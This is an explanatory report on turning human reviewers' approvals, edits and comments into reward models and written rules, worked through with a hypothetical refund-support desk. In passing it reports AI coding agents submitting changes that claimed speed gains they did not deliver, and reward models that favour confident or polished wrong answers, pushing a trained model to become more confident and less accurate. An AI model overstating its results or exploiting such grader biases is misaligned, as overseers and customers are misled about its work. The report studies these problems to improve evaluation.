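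The crowdworkers were told to look facts up, but they were not specialists and had no stake in the answers. Support staff know their own refund policy, so they should be harder to fool. The physicians' experience with citations suggests that experts can still be fooled, at least when a wrong answer appears to come with evidence.

### What approval is worth in practice

Software is one of the few areas where researchers can check approvals after the fact, because they can run the code again. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that AI coding agents had submitted to make public software run faster. A project's maintainers approve a pull request by merging it into their code. The researchers re-ran 30 of the merged changes. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three fell short of it, and nine brought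 no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover.

Maintainers also rejected some good work. Of 23 rejected changes that the researchers could run, six delivered the claimed improvement. That is 26%, compared with 60% of the merged changes, so maintainers' decisions seem to track quality to some extent. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose the two groups differently and tested them by different procedures.

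The maintainers' decisions were more closely linked to the agent's reputation than to the evidence for the change. Acceptance rose from 31–37% to 70% as an agent built up a good record in a project, but it was no higher for changes that came with tests. Considering an agent's record is sensible, but it makes approval a poor way to compare a trusted agent with a new one. Developers usually notice when code breaks, but someone has to measure the program's speed to notice that a change hasn't improved it.

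Developers respond to warnings they can see. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that each additional failed automated check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%. Unmerged pull requests also tended to be larger and to draw slightly more review comments.

Medicine provides stronger evidence that review works. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of messages that an AI drafted for doctors to send to patients. In the trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, whereas some of the experiments found uncritical acceptance. But clinicians in these trials could ignore a draft and write their own reply, and the drafts tended to be longer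 than clinicians' own messages, so many of the edits may have had nothing to do with errors. The low rate of use shows that the clinicians were selective, but not what share of the flawed drafts they failed to catch.

### Different reviewers, and no reviewer at all

Averages also hide differences between reviewers. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed closely on whether a chatbot had refused to answer (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely on whether it had made a factual error (0.64). In Beck's experiment, people who disliked AI caught more of its mistakes than people who liked it, and also changed more figures that were already correct.

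Suppose half the desk's staff are lenient and approve 98% of sound drafts and 60% of flawed ones, while the other half are strict and approve 92% and 20%. The averages are still 95% and 40%. But with 80% of drafts sound, the lenient half approves about 90% of its drafts and the strict half about 78%. If the desk tries a new version on a lenient team, approval could rise by six points with no change in draft quality. Assigning drafts to reviewers at random prevents this.

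Agreement between reviewers is reassuring only if they reached their views independently. If two reviewers each miss 40% of flawed drafts for unrelated reasons, only 16% will get past both. If the same confident wording persuades them both, the second review adds very little. Beck and colleagues similarly suggest that agreement in earlier research may have been high partly because everyone had seen the same AI suggestion.

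Qi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Duma and colleagues which found that most pull requests from AI agents receive no human review. A merge without review may mean only that nobody objected.

The support desk would face the same problem if it stopped checking routine replies to save time. Suppose half of its 10,000 weekly drafts are routine, and 90% of the routine drafts and 70% of the difficult ones are sound, so 80% are sound overall. Reviewers see only the difficult half and approve 78.5% of it, which makes the system look worse than when they checked everything. If the desk instead counts every unreviewed reply as approved, the approval rate is 89% and the system looks better, but the drafts are the same in both cases. The desk also sends out 500 flawed routine replies each week and gets no rejections from them to learn from.

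A draft's style can also affect whether anyone checks it. If a program sends only hesitant-sounding drafts to a reviewer, nobody will review the mistakes that sound confident. The desk needs to check a random sample of all its replies, including the ones it considers safe.

### Noisy feedback or a bad yardstick

Human feedback's poor reputation may come partly from how researchers have tested it. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that users' complaints did little to improve a model's answers to longer questions. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that such feedback does help, but that automatic graders fail to detect the improvement. When an LLM judge compared answers that their models had revised with and without the user's feedback, it often chose those revised without it.

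The researchers then looked only at cases where the answer written with feedback had fixed the fault and the other had not. In real conversations, the judge picked the fixed answer 34% of the time when the larger of two models had written both answers, and 54% of the time when the smaller model had. On answers with planted faults, it picked the fixed answer 54.6% of the time for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller one. The remaining cases were not all votes for the faulty answer, because the judge could also declare a tie.

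When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted fault, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did much worse when the answers also differed in other ways, and the models had changed the style more when they had no feedback to work from. Those cases were also harder, which explains some of the drop, but the pattern resembles the crowdworkers' tendency to favour an authoritative tone.

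The results for planted faults are more reliable than those for real conversations. The researchers used another automatic check to decide whether a repair had worked, and it agreed well with human annotators on the planted faults (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). They did not have people repeat the judge's comparisons on the full data because a small trial showed that the task was too difficult.

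This evidence supports using complaints, but it doesn't show that approvals are useful, because the researchers removed praise from the real conversations. They also removed complaints that reflected only one user's wishes, which left about half of the complaints. The results suggest that even a bare rejection is useful when it is correct. Telling the smaller model only that its answer was wrong raised the share of planted faults it fixed from 49% to about 60%, and telling it how to fix the fault raised the share to 81%.

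An LLM judge is therefore a risky way to check the desk's reviewers, since wording can sway the judge as well as the reviewers. To estimate how many sound drafts and how many flawed ones its staff approve, the desk needs people to judge a random sample again, with time to look up the facts and without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

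## Training a reward model on review records

A reward model trained on the support desk's records learns to predict what reviewers do, including which flawed drafts they approve. Reviewers in the earlier example stopped only 60% of flawed drafts, so even a perfect model of them would predict only a 60% chance that they would stop a draft that was certainly wrong. How far the desk can trust the scores depends on how it prepares the records and tests the model.

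### Turning records into examples

The desk can express a review as a preference pair, a yes-or-no label or an edit cost. A "corrected" draft here is one that a reviewer edited or rejected.

| Form | What the refund case provides | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | The reply promising ten days beats the draft promising five | Which of two replies a reviewer would choose |
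| Approve-or-correct label | The draft counts as corrected | The chance that a reviewer will correct a draft |
| Edit cost | One word in 80 changed, a cost of 0.0125 | How much of a draft a reviewer will change |

Pairs also come from reviewers who choose between two drafts, and from rankings (four ranked drafts make six pairs). A draft that a reviewer approves unchanged makes no pair, because there is nothing to compare it with.

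Pairs made from edits can also teach the reward model to recognise the staff's style instead of correct facts, because a person has always written part of the better reply and a model has always written the worse one. Leaving out edits that staff marked as matters of taste helps, as does adding pairs in which a model wrote both drafts.

The reward model also needs the documents the reviewer relied on. Without the bank's refund times, it can't learn why ten days is better than five, and it may learn to favour longer waits.

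### Three losses

A loss is a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a record. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

For pairs, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The reward model gives each draft a score, r. Suppose that a reviewer's impression of a draft is its score plus some random error, and that the reviewer picks the draft that makes the better impression. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one), then

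P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula in a similar way, from the difference between two uncertain scores. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If draft A scores one point higher than draft B, the model gives A a 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the reviewer chose A and 1.31 if the reviewer chose B. Widening a gap that is already large and correct hardly reduces the loss, so training concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong.

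The loss depends only on differences between the scores of replies to the same message, so adding ten points to every possible reply to that message would leave it unchanged. The desk can therefore use the scores to choose the best of several replies to a message, but not to justify a rule such as "send anything above three".

The formula also assumes that a single score explains everyone's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how this can fail. Choices can go in circles, for example if a reviewer prefers draft A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity. Reviewers can also want different things, and choices between two drafts are not enough to identify the different kinds of reviewer. Some reviewers also take less care than others. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) allows for this by multiplying the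 gap between the scores by a number for each reviewer, which is 1 in the standard model and 0 for someone who chooses at random.

For approve-or-correct labels, the model produces a score s for each draft, and the predicted chance of correction is p = σ(s). A high score is now bad. The loss, called binary cross-entropy, is

loss = −log p if the reviewer corrected the draft, and −log(1 − p) if not.

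If the model predicts an 80% chance of correction, the loss is 0.22 when the reviewer corrected the draft and 1.61 when the reviewer approved it. Meta's model for predicting heart reactions also learns from a yes-or-no outcome. The loss assumes that every reviewer applies the same standard and that a label always means the same thing, so a correction for taste counts as much as a correction of a false promise.

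For edit costs, the usual loss is squared error:

loss = (predicted cost − actual cost)².

The loss is lowest when the model predicts the average edit cost. If half the reviewers would leave a draft alone and half would rewrite it completely, the model predicts 0.5, although nobody would change half of it. Replacing a greeting also counts for more in the loss than correcting a wrong refund date, because it changes more words. The desk could give factual corrections a higher edit cost, or first predict whether a reviewer will correct the draft and then by how much. Predicting in two steps suits the desk's data, since most drafts have an edit cost of zero.

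The approve-or-correct label is probably the best place for the desk to start. Every review produces one, and staff can easily understand and check the prediction.

### Correcting for rare labels

In the example, reviewers corrected 1,600 of 10,000 drafts, or 16%. To save computing time, the desk might train on those 1,600 and a random 1,600 of the 8,400 approved drafts. Corrections then make up half of the training set, so the model will overestimate how often reviewers correct drafts in live traffic.

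If the model fits this balanced set well, reviewers corrected 80 of every 100 drafts to which it gives an 80% chance of correction, and approved the other 20. But the set includes only 19% of the desk's approved drafts, so those 20 represent 105 in live traffic. The real chance of correction for these drafts is therefore 80 in 185, or about 43%.

The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

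live odds = predicted odds × (odds of correction in live traffic ÷ odds in the training set).

Here that is 4 × (0.16/0.84) ÷ 1 = 0.76, and 0.76/1.76 is again 43%. By the same rule, a prediction of 50% becomes 16%.

The rule lowers every prediction but keeps them in the same order, so it does not change which of several drafts the desk picks as the best. It matters when the desk uses the number itself, for example to send any draft with a risk above 30% to a senior colleague. With corrections at 16%, the desk could also avoid the problem by training on all of its records. Balancing is more useful for rarer events, such as a complaint to the regulator.

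### Weighting for selective review

The records are also unrepresentative if some drafts are more likely than others to be reviewed. Suppose the desk checks all 5,000 of its difficult drafts each week but only a random 500 of its 5,000 routine ones. At the rates used earlier, reviewers correct 21.5% of the difficult drafts they check and 10.5% of the routine ones. The correction rate in the records is then 20.5%, compared with 16% if reviewers checked every draft.

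Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each record's loss by the probability that its draft would get a review. Each routine record then counts ten times and each difficult one once. The weighted correction rate is (1,075 + 525) / 10,000, or 16%.

The desk has to store each draft's probability of review when it selects the draft, because it may not be able to reconstruct that number later. No weight can make up for a group that nobody reviews. Very large weights are also a problem, since one careless click on a draft with a 1-in-200 chance of review would count as 200 reviews. The desk can avoid both problems by reviewing at least a few per cent of every group.

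When users choose whether to respond, a company has to estimate these probabilities, and weighting alone may not help. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* tested this on three public datasets by hiding some positive labels, as if satisfied users had not clicked. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each method explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
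|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| Basic weighting | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| Estimate what each silence means | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Basic weighting did little because it still treated a missing click as dislike. The best method trains one model to predict satisfaction and another to predict whether a user will click. If a user has an 80% chance of being satisfied and satisfied users click 30% of the time, there is still a 74% chance that a user who doesn't click was satisfied. The method trains on that probability instead of labelling the user dissatisfied. The researchers chose the click probabilities themselves and assumed that every click was sincere, so real clicks would probably be harder to learn from.

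### Harsh and lenient reviewers

Two reviewers may label the same draft differently because one is stricter. The desk can keep one score s for the draft and add an offset b and a slope a for each reviewer:

P(reviewer j corrects the draft) = σ(a_j × s + b_j).

A strict reviewer has a high offset, and a reviewer whose decisions hardly depend on the draft has a slope near zero. One advantage of asking a reviewer to choose between two drafts is that strictness affects both equally and so cancels out.

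New reviewers have too few records for a reliable estimate, so statisticians pull each person's estimate towards the group average. This is called shrinkage. The weight on the person's own estimate is

weight = variance between reviewers ÷ (variance between reviewers + sampling variance of the estimate).

Suppose the offsets of the desk's staff have a variance of 0.25 and reviewers correct 16% of drafts. A newcomer's offset estimated from 20 reviews then has a sampling variance of about 0.37, so the newcomer's own record gets a weight of 0.40 and the staff average gets 0.60. After 2,000 reviews, the weight on a reviewer's own record is about 0.99.

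*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used shrinkage to estimate a separate adjustment for each of 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. This predicted held-out scores with 8.6% less error than a single adjustment for everyone, while separate adjustments without shrinkage gave 7.0% less. Most of the gain remained when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, so it came mainly from knowing who tends to give high marks. Accuracy at predicting the preferred answer in a pair stayed at 68.3%, because shifting or stretching a person's scale does not change which answer ranks higher.

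An offset measures how strict a reviewer is compared with colleagues, but not whether the strictness is justified. If only one reviewer looks up refund dates, that reviewer will seem harsh, and the adjustment will discount the corrections the desk most needs. A reviewer may also seem harsh because they get the hardest cases, unless the desk assigns cases at random.

Offsets can't remove an influence that affects all reviewers, such as a month-end backlog. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that errors from shared working conditions can persist no matter how many raters' judgements a developer pools. The argument is mathematical and its figures are illustrative, so the size of the effect is still unknown.

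### Keeping length and tone out of the score

If correct replies also tend to be longer or more confident, the reward model can learn to reward length and confidence, since using anything that predicts reviewers' decisions reduces the loss. The desk can start by comparing scores with the simple counts used in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), such as characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. A correlation doesn't prove a fault, because a complicated complaint may need a long reply. A better test is to rewrite a reply at a different length without changing its content and see whether the score changes.

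*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) summarises the usual remedies. Developers can balance the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, penalise length, or train separate scores for length and quality and discard the length score. They can also average several reward models, but the models often share the same errors.

Trying to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can make it penalise length too heavily. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer almost three times as long. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised length so much that they chose some wrong answers over correct but wordy ones. The study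 also added "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of correct answers to a range of questions, and the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. At a support desk, a similar model might mark down an agent who honestly tells a customer that the refund date needs checking.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and it got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. The rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy did not occur without the penalty. Its results on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a company that tested only those would have missed the drop in accuracy.

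*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects several biases in a reward model at once without retraining it. It finds the pattern inside the model associated with a feature such as length, then reduces that pattern's influence on the final score. On pairs where style conflicted with people's choices, five reward models picked the preferred answer only 32.8% of the time. The edits raised this to 50.8%, which is a large gain but still only about chance. Two small language models trained against one of the edited reward models wrote shorter answers than when trained against the unedited version. An LLM judge rated the answers' quality as higher for one model and about the same for the other.

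The desk can also address the problem through its training data. The two versions of the refund reply suit this well because they differ only in the date, so length and tone can't explain why one is better. Staff could write more such pairs for common mistakes. They could also reword correct replies without changing their content and train the model to give both versions the same score.

### Reward models that write a critique first

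The models described so far produce only a number. Others write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one. Developers usually train them by rewarding the right choice, but with only two options a model can often choose correctly for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with those written by people. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was still flawed 26% of the time. For a specialised model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 44%.

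Wang and colleagues therefore reward the critique as well. A wrong choice earns 0 and a right choice earns 1, plus a bonus if the critique makes the same main points as a human critique. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, compares the two critiques. In a small check on 49 examples, GPT-5 mini correctly identified critiques as sound or flawed 86% of the time when it had a human critique for comparison, but only 49% of the time without one.

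Most records have no human critique, and rewarding the reward model's critiques only on records that had one worked worse than ignoring the human critiques. The researchers solved this by training a second model on the human critiques to predict the reward for the remaining records. They kept updating this second model during training because its predictions became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed.

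The paper's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the same model trained without the bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) Four conventional reward models, three of about the same size and one with 70 billion parameters, scored between 65.7% and 71.8%. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 73.0%, higher than all four.

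The critiques made more difference when the reward model was used to train a chatbot. Wang and colleagues trained one chatbot with each version of the smaller reward model and had four LLM judges compare the results. The chatbot trained with the bonus won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. The judges may share some of the reward model's biases, so a comparison by people would be more convincing.

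The desk's reviewers already write comments such as "Her bank takes ten days", which could serve as the human critiques. However, a conventional reward model would take less compute to run and, at small sizes, would probably be at least as accurate. The desk could also use the comments to improve an LLM judge's instructions, without training a model.

### Testing the reward model

Randomly splitting records into training and test sets makes a reward model look better than it is, because the same reviewers and almost identical cases appear in both sets. The desk should run three separate tests, each keeping all drafts from one case in the same set.

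1. **Later records.** Train on reviews up to September and test on October's. This shows whether the model copes with new products and policies.
2. **Unfamiliar reviewers.** Leave some staff out of training. Raj trained a reward model on the choices of 1,113 people and tested it on 278 others, where it predicted 64% of choices correctly.
3. **A newer drafting model.** Test on drafts from a version that the reward model has not seen. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, explain that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as training changes the outputs it has to score.

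The desk should not expect a reward model to predict reviewers' choices with 100% accuracy, because reviewers disagree with one another. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If their disagreements came from random mistakes, equally likely on every pair, a reward model that always picked the better answer would match any one contractor's choices only about 84% of the time.

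Calibration is a separate test. If the model is well calibrated, reviewers will correct about 43 of every 100 drafts it gives a 43% chance of correction. The desk should check this on ordinary live traffic, separately for routine and difficult cases and for each drafting model. For scores trained on pairs, a draft that scores one point higher than another should win the comparison about 73% of the time.

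Even a well-calibrated prediction is only the chance that a reviewer will correct the draft. The desk can convert it into the chance that the draft is flawed by rearranging the earlier formula for approval. At the example's rates, a 43% chance of correction means a 69% chance of a flaw, as long as reviewers catch flaws equally well in every kind of draft.

Overall accuracy can also hide a bias towards polished style. Suppose the better reply is also the more polished one in 80% of test pairs. A model that gets 95% of those pairs right and only 40% of the others still scores 84%. The desk can test for this bias by writing four replies to each of a few hundred messages: a right and a wrong one in a short, plain style, and the same two in a long, confident style. It should then report separately how often the model scores the plain correct reply higher than the confident wrong one.

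A fixed set of test replies cannot prove that a bias has gone. Lamparth and colleagues show mathematically that removing a bias, replacing it with another and overcorrecting for it can all produce the same scores on such a set. They recommend testing the replies that result from using the reward model. For instance, the desk could generate 16 drafts for each message, keep the highest-scoring one, and have people check the selected drafts for accuracy, length, confidence and flattery. This test matters more when the desk optimises harder against the score.

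### What RewardBench 2 can tell a company

Companies can also compare reward models on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, relevance and questions with several equally good answers. In most of the test, the model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

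The benchmark is a good guide for choosing a ready-made model to select among drafts. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on several other tests, and their scores on those tests correlated strongly with their benchmark scores (0.87).

A reward model's benchmark score is a much weaker guide to results in reinforcement learning. In trials with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, provided they suited the model being trained. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the model being trained. Malik and colleagues advise companies to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own system rather than use that reward model itself.

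A high benchmark score doesn't show whether a reward model has learned the desk's refund policy, predicts the decisions of the desk's reviewers or gives calibrated probabilities. Training on the desk's records might lower the score while making the model more useful for refunds. The desk could still run the benchmark before and after training to check whether the model has lost general ability.

Benchmarks can also become less informative over time. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, by 2024, the best reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the language models trained with those reward models.

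## Turning reviewers' comments and edits into written rules

A reward model turns the comment "Her bank takes ten days" into a slightly lower score for one draft. The desk could instead save the comment and show it to the drafting model when another customer of that bank asks about a refund. This doesn't change the model's weights, staff can read what the system has stored, and a single comment can change the next reply. But a person or a program has to work out what each comment or edit means, which later cases it applies to and whether it is still true.

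### Inferring preferences from edits

Many edits come without a comment, so a program has to infer the reason. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues defined this problem in 2024 in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* and named it PRELUDE. In each round, a user supplies a document, a model writes a draft and the user edits it. The size of the edit is measured by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the edited version. The aim is to keep the total distance low over many rounds.

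Their algorithm, CIPHER, repeats five steps:

1. Convert the new document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and find the one or five most similar past documents.
2. If there are several, ask a language model to combine the preferences stored with them into one short description.
3. Add the description to the prompt and write the draft.
4. Measure the user's edits. If the cost is within a set tolerance, keep the description. If it is higher, ask the language model what preference would explain the edits.
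5. Store the result with the new document.

In the main test, GPT-4 played the user for 200 rounds. Its hidden preferences depended on the document's source, for example bullet points for Wikipedia pages and questions and answers for film reviews. Compared with no learning, CIPHER reduced the total amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. That was still four to five times as much editing as for a model given the true preferences in its prompt. Gao and colleagues found that the most common problem was in step 4, where the language model often missed a preference such as "brief".

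Storing preferences separately for different kinds of document made a large difference. Two simpler methods, which inferred one preference and applied it to every document, produced summaries that needed 20% and 35% more editing than those produced with no learning. In a small human evaluation, a panel of seven preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the best rival method in 11 of 15 comparisons.

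CIPHER would need changes before the support desk could use it. Its prompt covers only writing style and formatting, so it might never record a refund date. Even a one-token tolerance could also make it count the draft with the wrong refund date as a success.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found that edit distance was only weakly related to how well a system had inferred the user's preferences. It varied a lot even between drafts written from the same preferences. The paper's method, PROSE, compares the model's draft with something the user wrote independently, and revises its description of the user's preferences until the two texts are close. It then drops any part of the description that the user's earlier writing does not support. PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER on a new benchmark, again with a simulated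 user.

Dropping unsupported preferences makes sense for style, since a real preference should show up repeatedly, but it would be a mistake for facts. A single correction to this bank's refund time is worth keeping, because no other reviewer may have looked it up.

### Deciding where a comment applies

A written comment removes some of the guesswork, but reviewers rarely say which cases it applies to. Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* describes this problem in an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents. In one example, the assistant recommended the function `weekofyear()`, which works in several kinds of database but not in PostgreSQL, the one its users preferred. An expert commented that answers should be compatible with PostgreSQL.

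The assistant first has to decide when the comment applies, which Databricks calls scoping. This comment should affect answers to later questions about database queries, but not an answer about which charting tool to use. The assistant stores every comment and retrieves those that seem relevant to each new question.

The assistant also has to decide which of its components should change. Databricks calls this assignment. The assistant writes a search query, retrieves documents and composes an answer. When a user later asked how to find the difference between two dates, it added PostgreSQL to the search query as well as to the answer. If only the answer step had changed, the assistant might have written a PostgreSQL answer from documents about another database.

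In Databricks' test on its own product, with 32 comments, the assistant's adherence to the experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80% on questions it had not seen before. Databricks wrote the comments from a prepared list of expectations, and two LLM judges graded the answers. The adherence judge used the same expectations, so the rise shows that the assistant followed the comments. The low starting score is unsurprising, since the assistant had no way to know what the experts wanted. The other judge compared the answers with reference answers, which is closer to a test of correctness. That score rose by 12 percentage points.

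The comment "Her bank takes ten days" raises both problems. If the desk applies it only to this customer, the next customer of the same bank will get the wrong date, and if the desk applies it to every refund, customers of other banks will. It may be best to put the refund time in the help documents, where staff can find it too, and keep the prompt for instructions about how to write a reply.

Even when a model is given the right rule, it may not follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections that one developer had given to coding agents over about two months, and tested whether six models followed them in 19 later tasks.

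| What the model received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved from a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with stated scope, plus a check of the result | 70.1% |

Choosing the relevant rules made no difference here, at least with a list this short. Stating each rule's scope and checking the result helped much more. TellOnce, which Zhou and colleagues built on this finding, writes a check for each rule where it can and has the model revise work that fails. In tests with simulated users, it broke fewer preferences than four alternatives in all six combinations of model and benchmark. For the desk, a simple program could compare any refund date in a draft with the table of bank times, which is more dependable than instructing the model to get the date right.

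### Teaching a judge with rules and cases

Comments can also improve the LLM judge that grades drafts. Databricks' *MemAlign* gives an example similar to the refund case. A customer complains about a double charge, and a chatbot explains the cause and says one charge will be reversed within 5–7 business days. An unadjusted judge approves the reply. An expert agrees that it is correct but rejects it as cold, and says it should open with reassurance.

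In MemAlign, experts first grade a batch of examples and explain their grades. A language model turns the explanations into general rules, and the system also saves individual cases, especially those the judge got wrong. For each new draft, the judge receives its original criteria, all the rules and the most similar saved cases (five by default).

Databricks compared MemAlign with prompt optimisers such as GEPA and MIPROv2, using up to 50 examples per judge. Updating a judge with MemAlign took about 40 seconds and cost $0.03, while the optimisers took between 9 and 85 minutes and cost $1–5. On unseen examples, MemAlign was better at judging whether answers were correct and about as good on the other criteria. However, each judgement takes up to a second longer because MemAlign has to search its saved cases.

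The money saved is trivial compared with the cost of having experts grade 50 examples. The speed is more useful, because an expert can explain a mistake and see almost at once whether the judge has changed. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the main comparison used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini.

Comments are more useful than bare labels (a score or a pass/fail mark) mainly when there are very few examples. Databricks tested this on one dataset, which assessed whether answers interpreted technical jargon correctly. Comments had a slight advantage with five examples or fewer, and the gap narrowed after that. The advantage would probably last longer where the reason for a grade is a fact that the judge can't infer. For example, fifty rejected refund replies might show a judge that something is wrong with them, but a comment can give the correct refund period of ten days.

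### The notebook test

In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues applied the method to a harder task at Databricks. Genie Code is an assistant that writes machine-learning notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Nine judges each scored one aspect of a notebook from 1 to 3. Experts graded 50 notebooks on the same scale and gave short reasons. The researchers taught the judges with three quarters of the notebooks and tested them on the rest, rotating the notebooks until each had been used for testing.

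The table shows the average gap between a judge's score and the experts' score.

| Aspect | Original judge | Rules and cases | Rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Using the trained model | 0.562 | 0.125 | No clear change |
| Handling missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 | No change |
| Logging experiments | 0.062 | No clear change | 0.396 |

The gap shrank by 74–89% on the first three aspects. Rules alone did much worse, and they worsened a judge that had agreed with the experts almost perfectly. Nosov and colleagues had expected the saved cases to be the weak part, because 50 notebooks are too few to contain a close match for every new one. A rule such as "penalise missing logs" probably doesn't specify how severe the penalty should be, while a graded case shows it.

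The judge of data exploration also started far from the experts (0.407), but it did not improve. The experts disagreed with one another most on this aspect, so their grades gave the judge no consistent standard to learn. More grades would not have helped until the experts agreed on what good exploration looks like.

### Inheriting the experts' mistakes

A smaller gap means a judge agrees more closely with the experts, whether or not the experts are right. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the biases and inconsistencies in those evaluations. A judge that learns from stored comments has the same problem.

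Suppose the desk teaches its judge with 50 random drafts, graded by reviewers who approve 40% of flawed drafts. About ten are flawed, and the reviewers mark four of those as good. If one of the four promises a refund in five days to a customer whose bank takes ten, MemAlign may retrieve it as a precedent whenever a similar draft arrives. The judge could then repeat the mistake across all 10,000 drafts a week, whereas a careless reviewer affects only the drafts they see. The judge's measured agreement with reviewers would still be high if the reviewers made the same mistake in the test set.

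The desk should therefore teach the judge using drafts that experts have checked against the facts, taking more time than a routine review allows. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* recommends 50–100 examples, several experts and at least 30% negative ratings. Reviewers correct only 16% of the desk's drafts, so a random 50 would contain about eight negative examples, short of the recommended minimum of fifteen. The desk would have to add more flawed drafts deliberately, including some that reviewers had approved.

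### Conflicts between rules

Rules accumulate quickly when every reviewer can add one, and some will contradict others. For example, one reviewer may want every reply to open with an apology, while another wants the refund date first. *SCOPE* (2025), a method for improving the instructions given to AI agents, has a language model look first for contradictions, then for narrow rules that a broader one already covers, then for similar rules to merge. This order makes sense because merging two contradictory rules would hide the disagreement. When the model finds a contradiction, the desk's manager should decide which reviewer is right.

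Some rules seem to conflict only because their conditions are missing. "Refunds take five days" and "refunds take ten days" contradict each other unless the second is limited to a particular bank. An automatic clean-up could delete the exception as an error, so each rule should include its conditions.

Cursor's code reviewer, Bugbot, uses developers' reactions to decide which rules to keep. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that it drafts rules from developers' downvotes, replies and comments about bugs it missed. It tries each rule on later code changes, activates it if the signals are good enough and can disable it if they turn consistently bad. The feature has been enabled for more than 110,000 code repositories and has produced over 44,000 rules. However, a rule that suppresses correct but irritating warnings could also get good reactions.

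Learned rules can also conflict with rules that a company maintains elsewhere. In *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a Bugbot customer complains that the learned rules are kept in a separate dashboard with no version history. The customer wants a person to approve each rule through the same process as a code change. The support desk could require the same approval for any rule that affects what it promises customers.

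### Rules that outlive their reason

A correct rule becomes wrong if the bank speeds up its refunds to three days. The system might not hear of the change, because the reviewer who wrote the rule has moved on and customers rarely complain about money that arrives early. TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it, so this rule would stay.

Models are poor at noticing such changes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 400 situations in which a later message made an earlier fact out of date without saying so. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg and then asks for help with the week's commute. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

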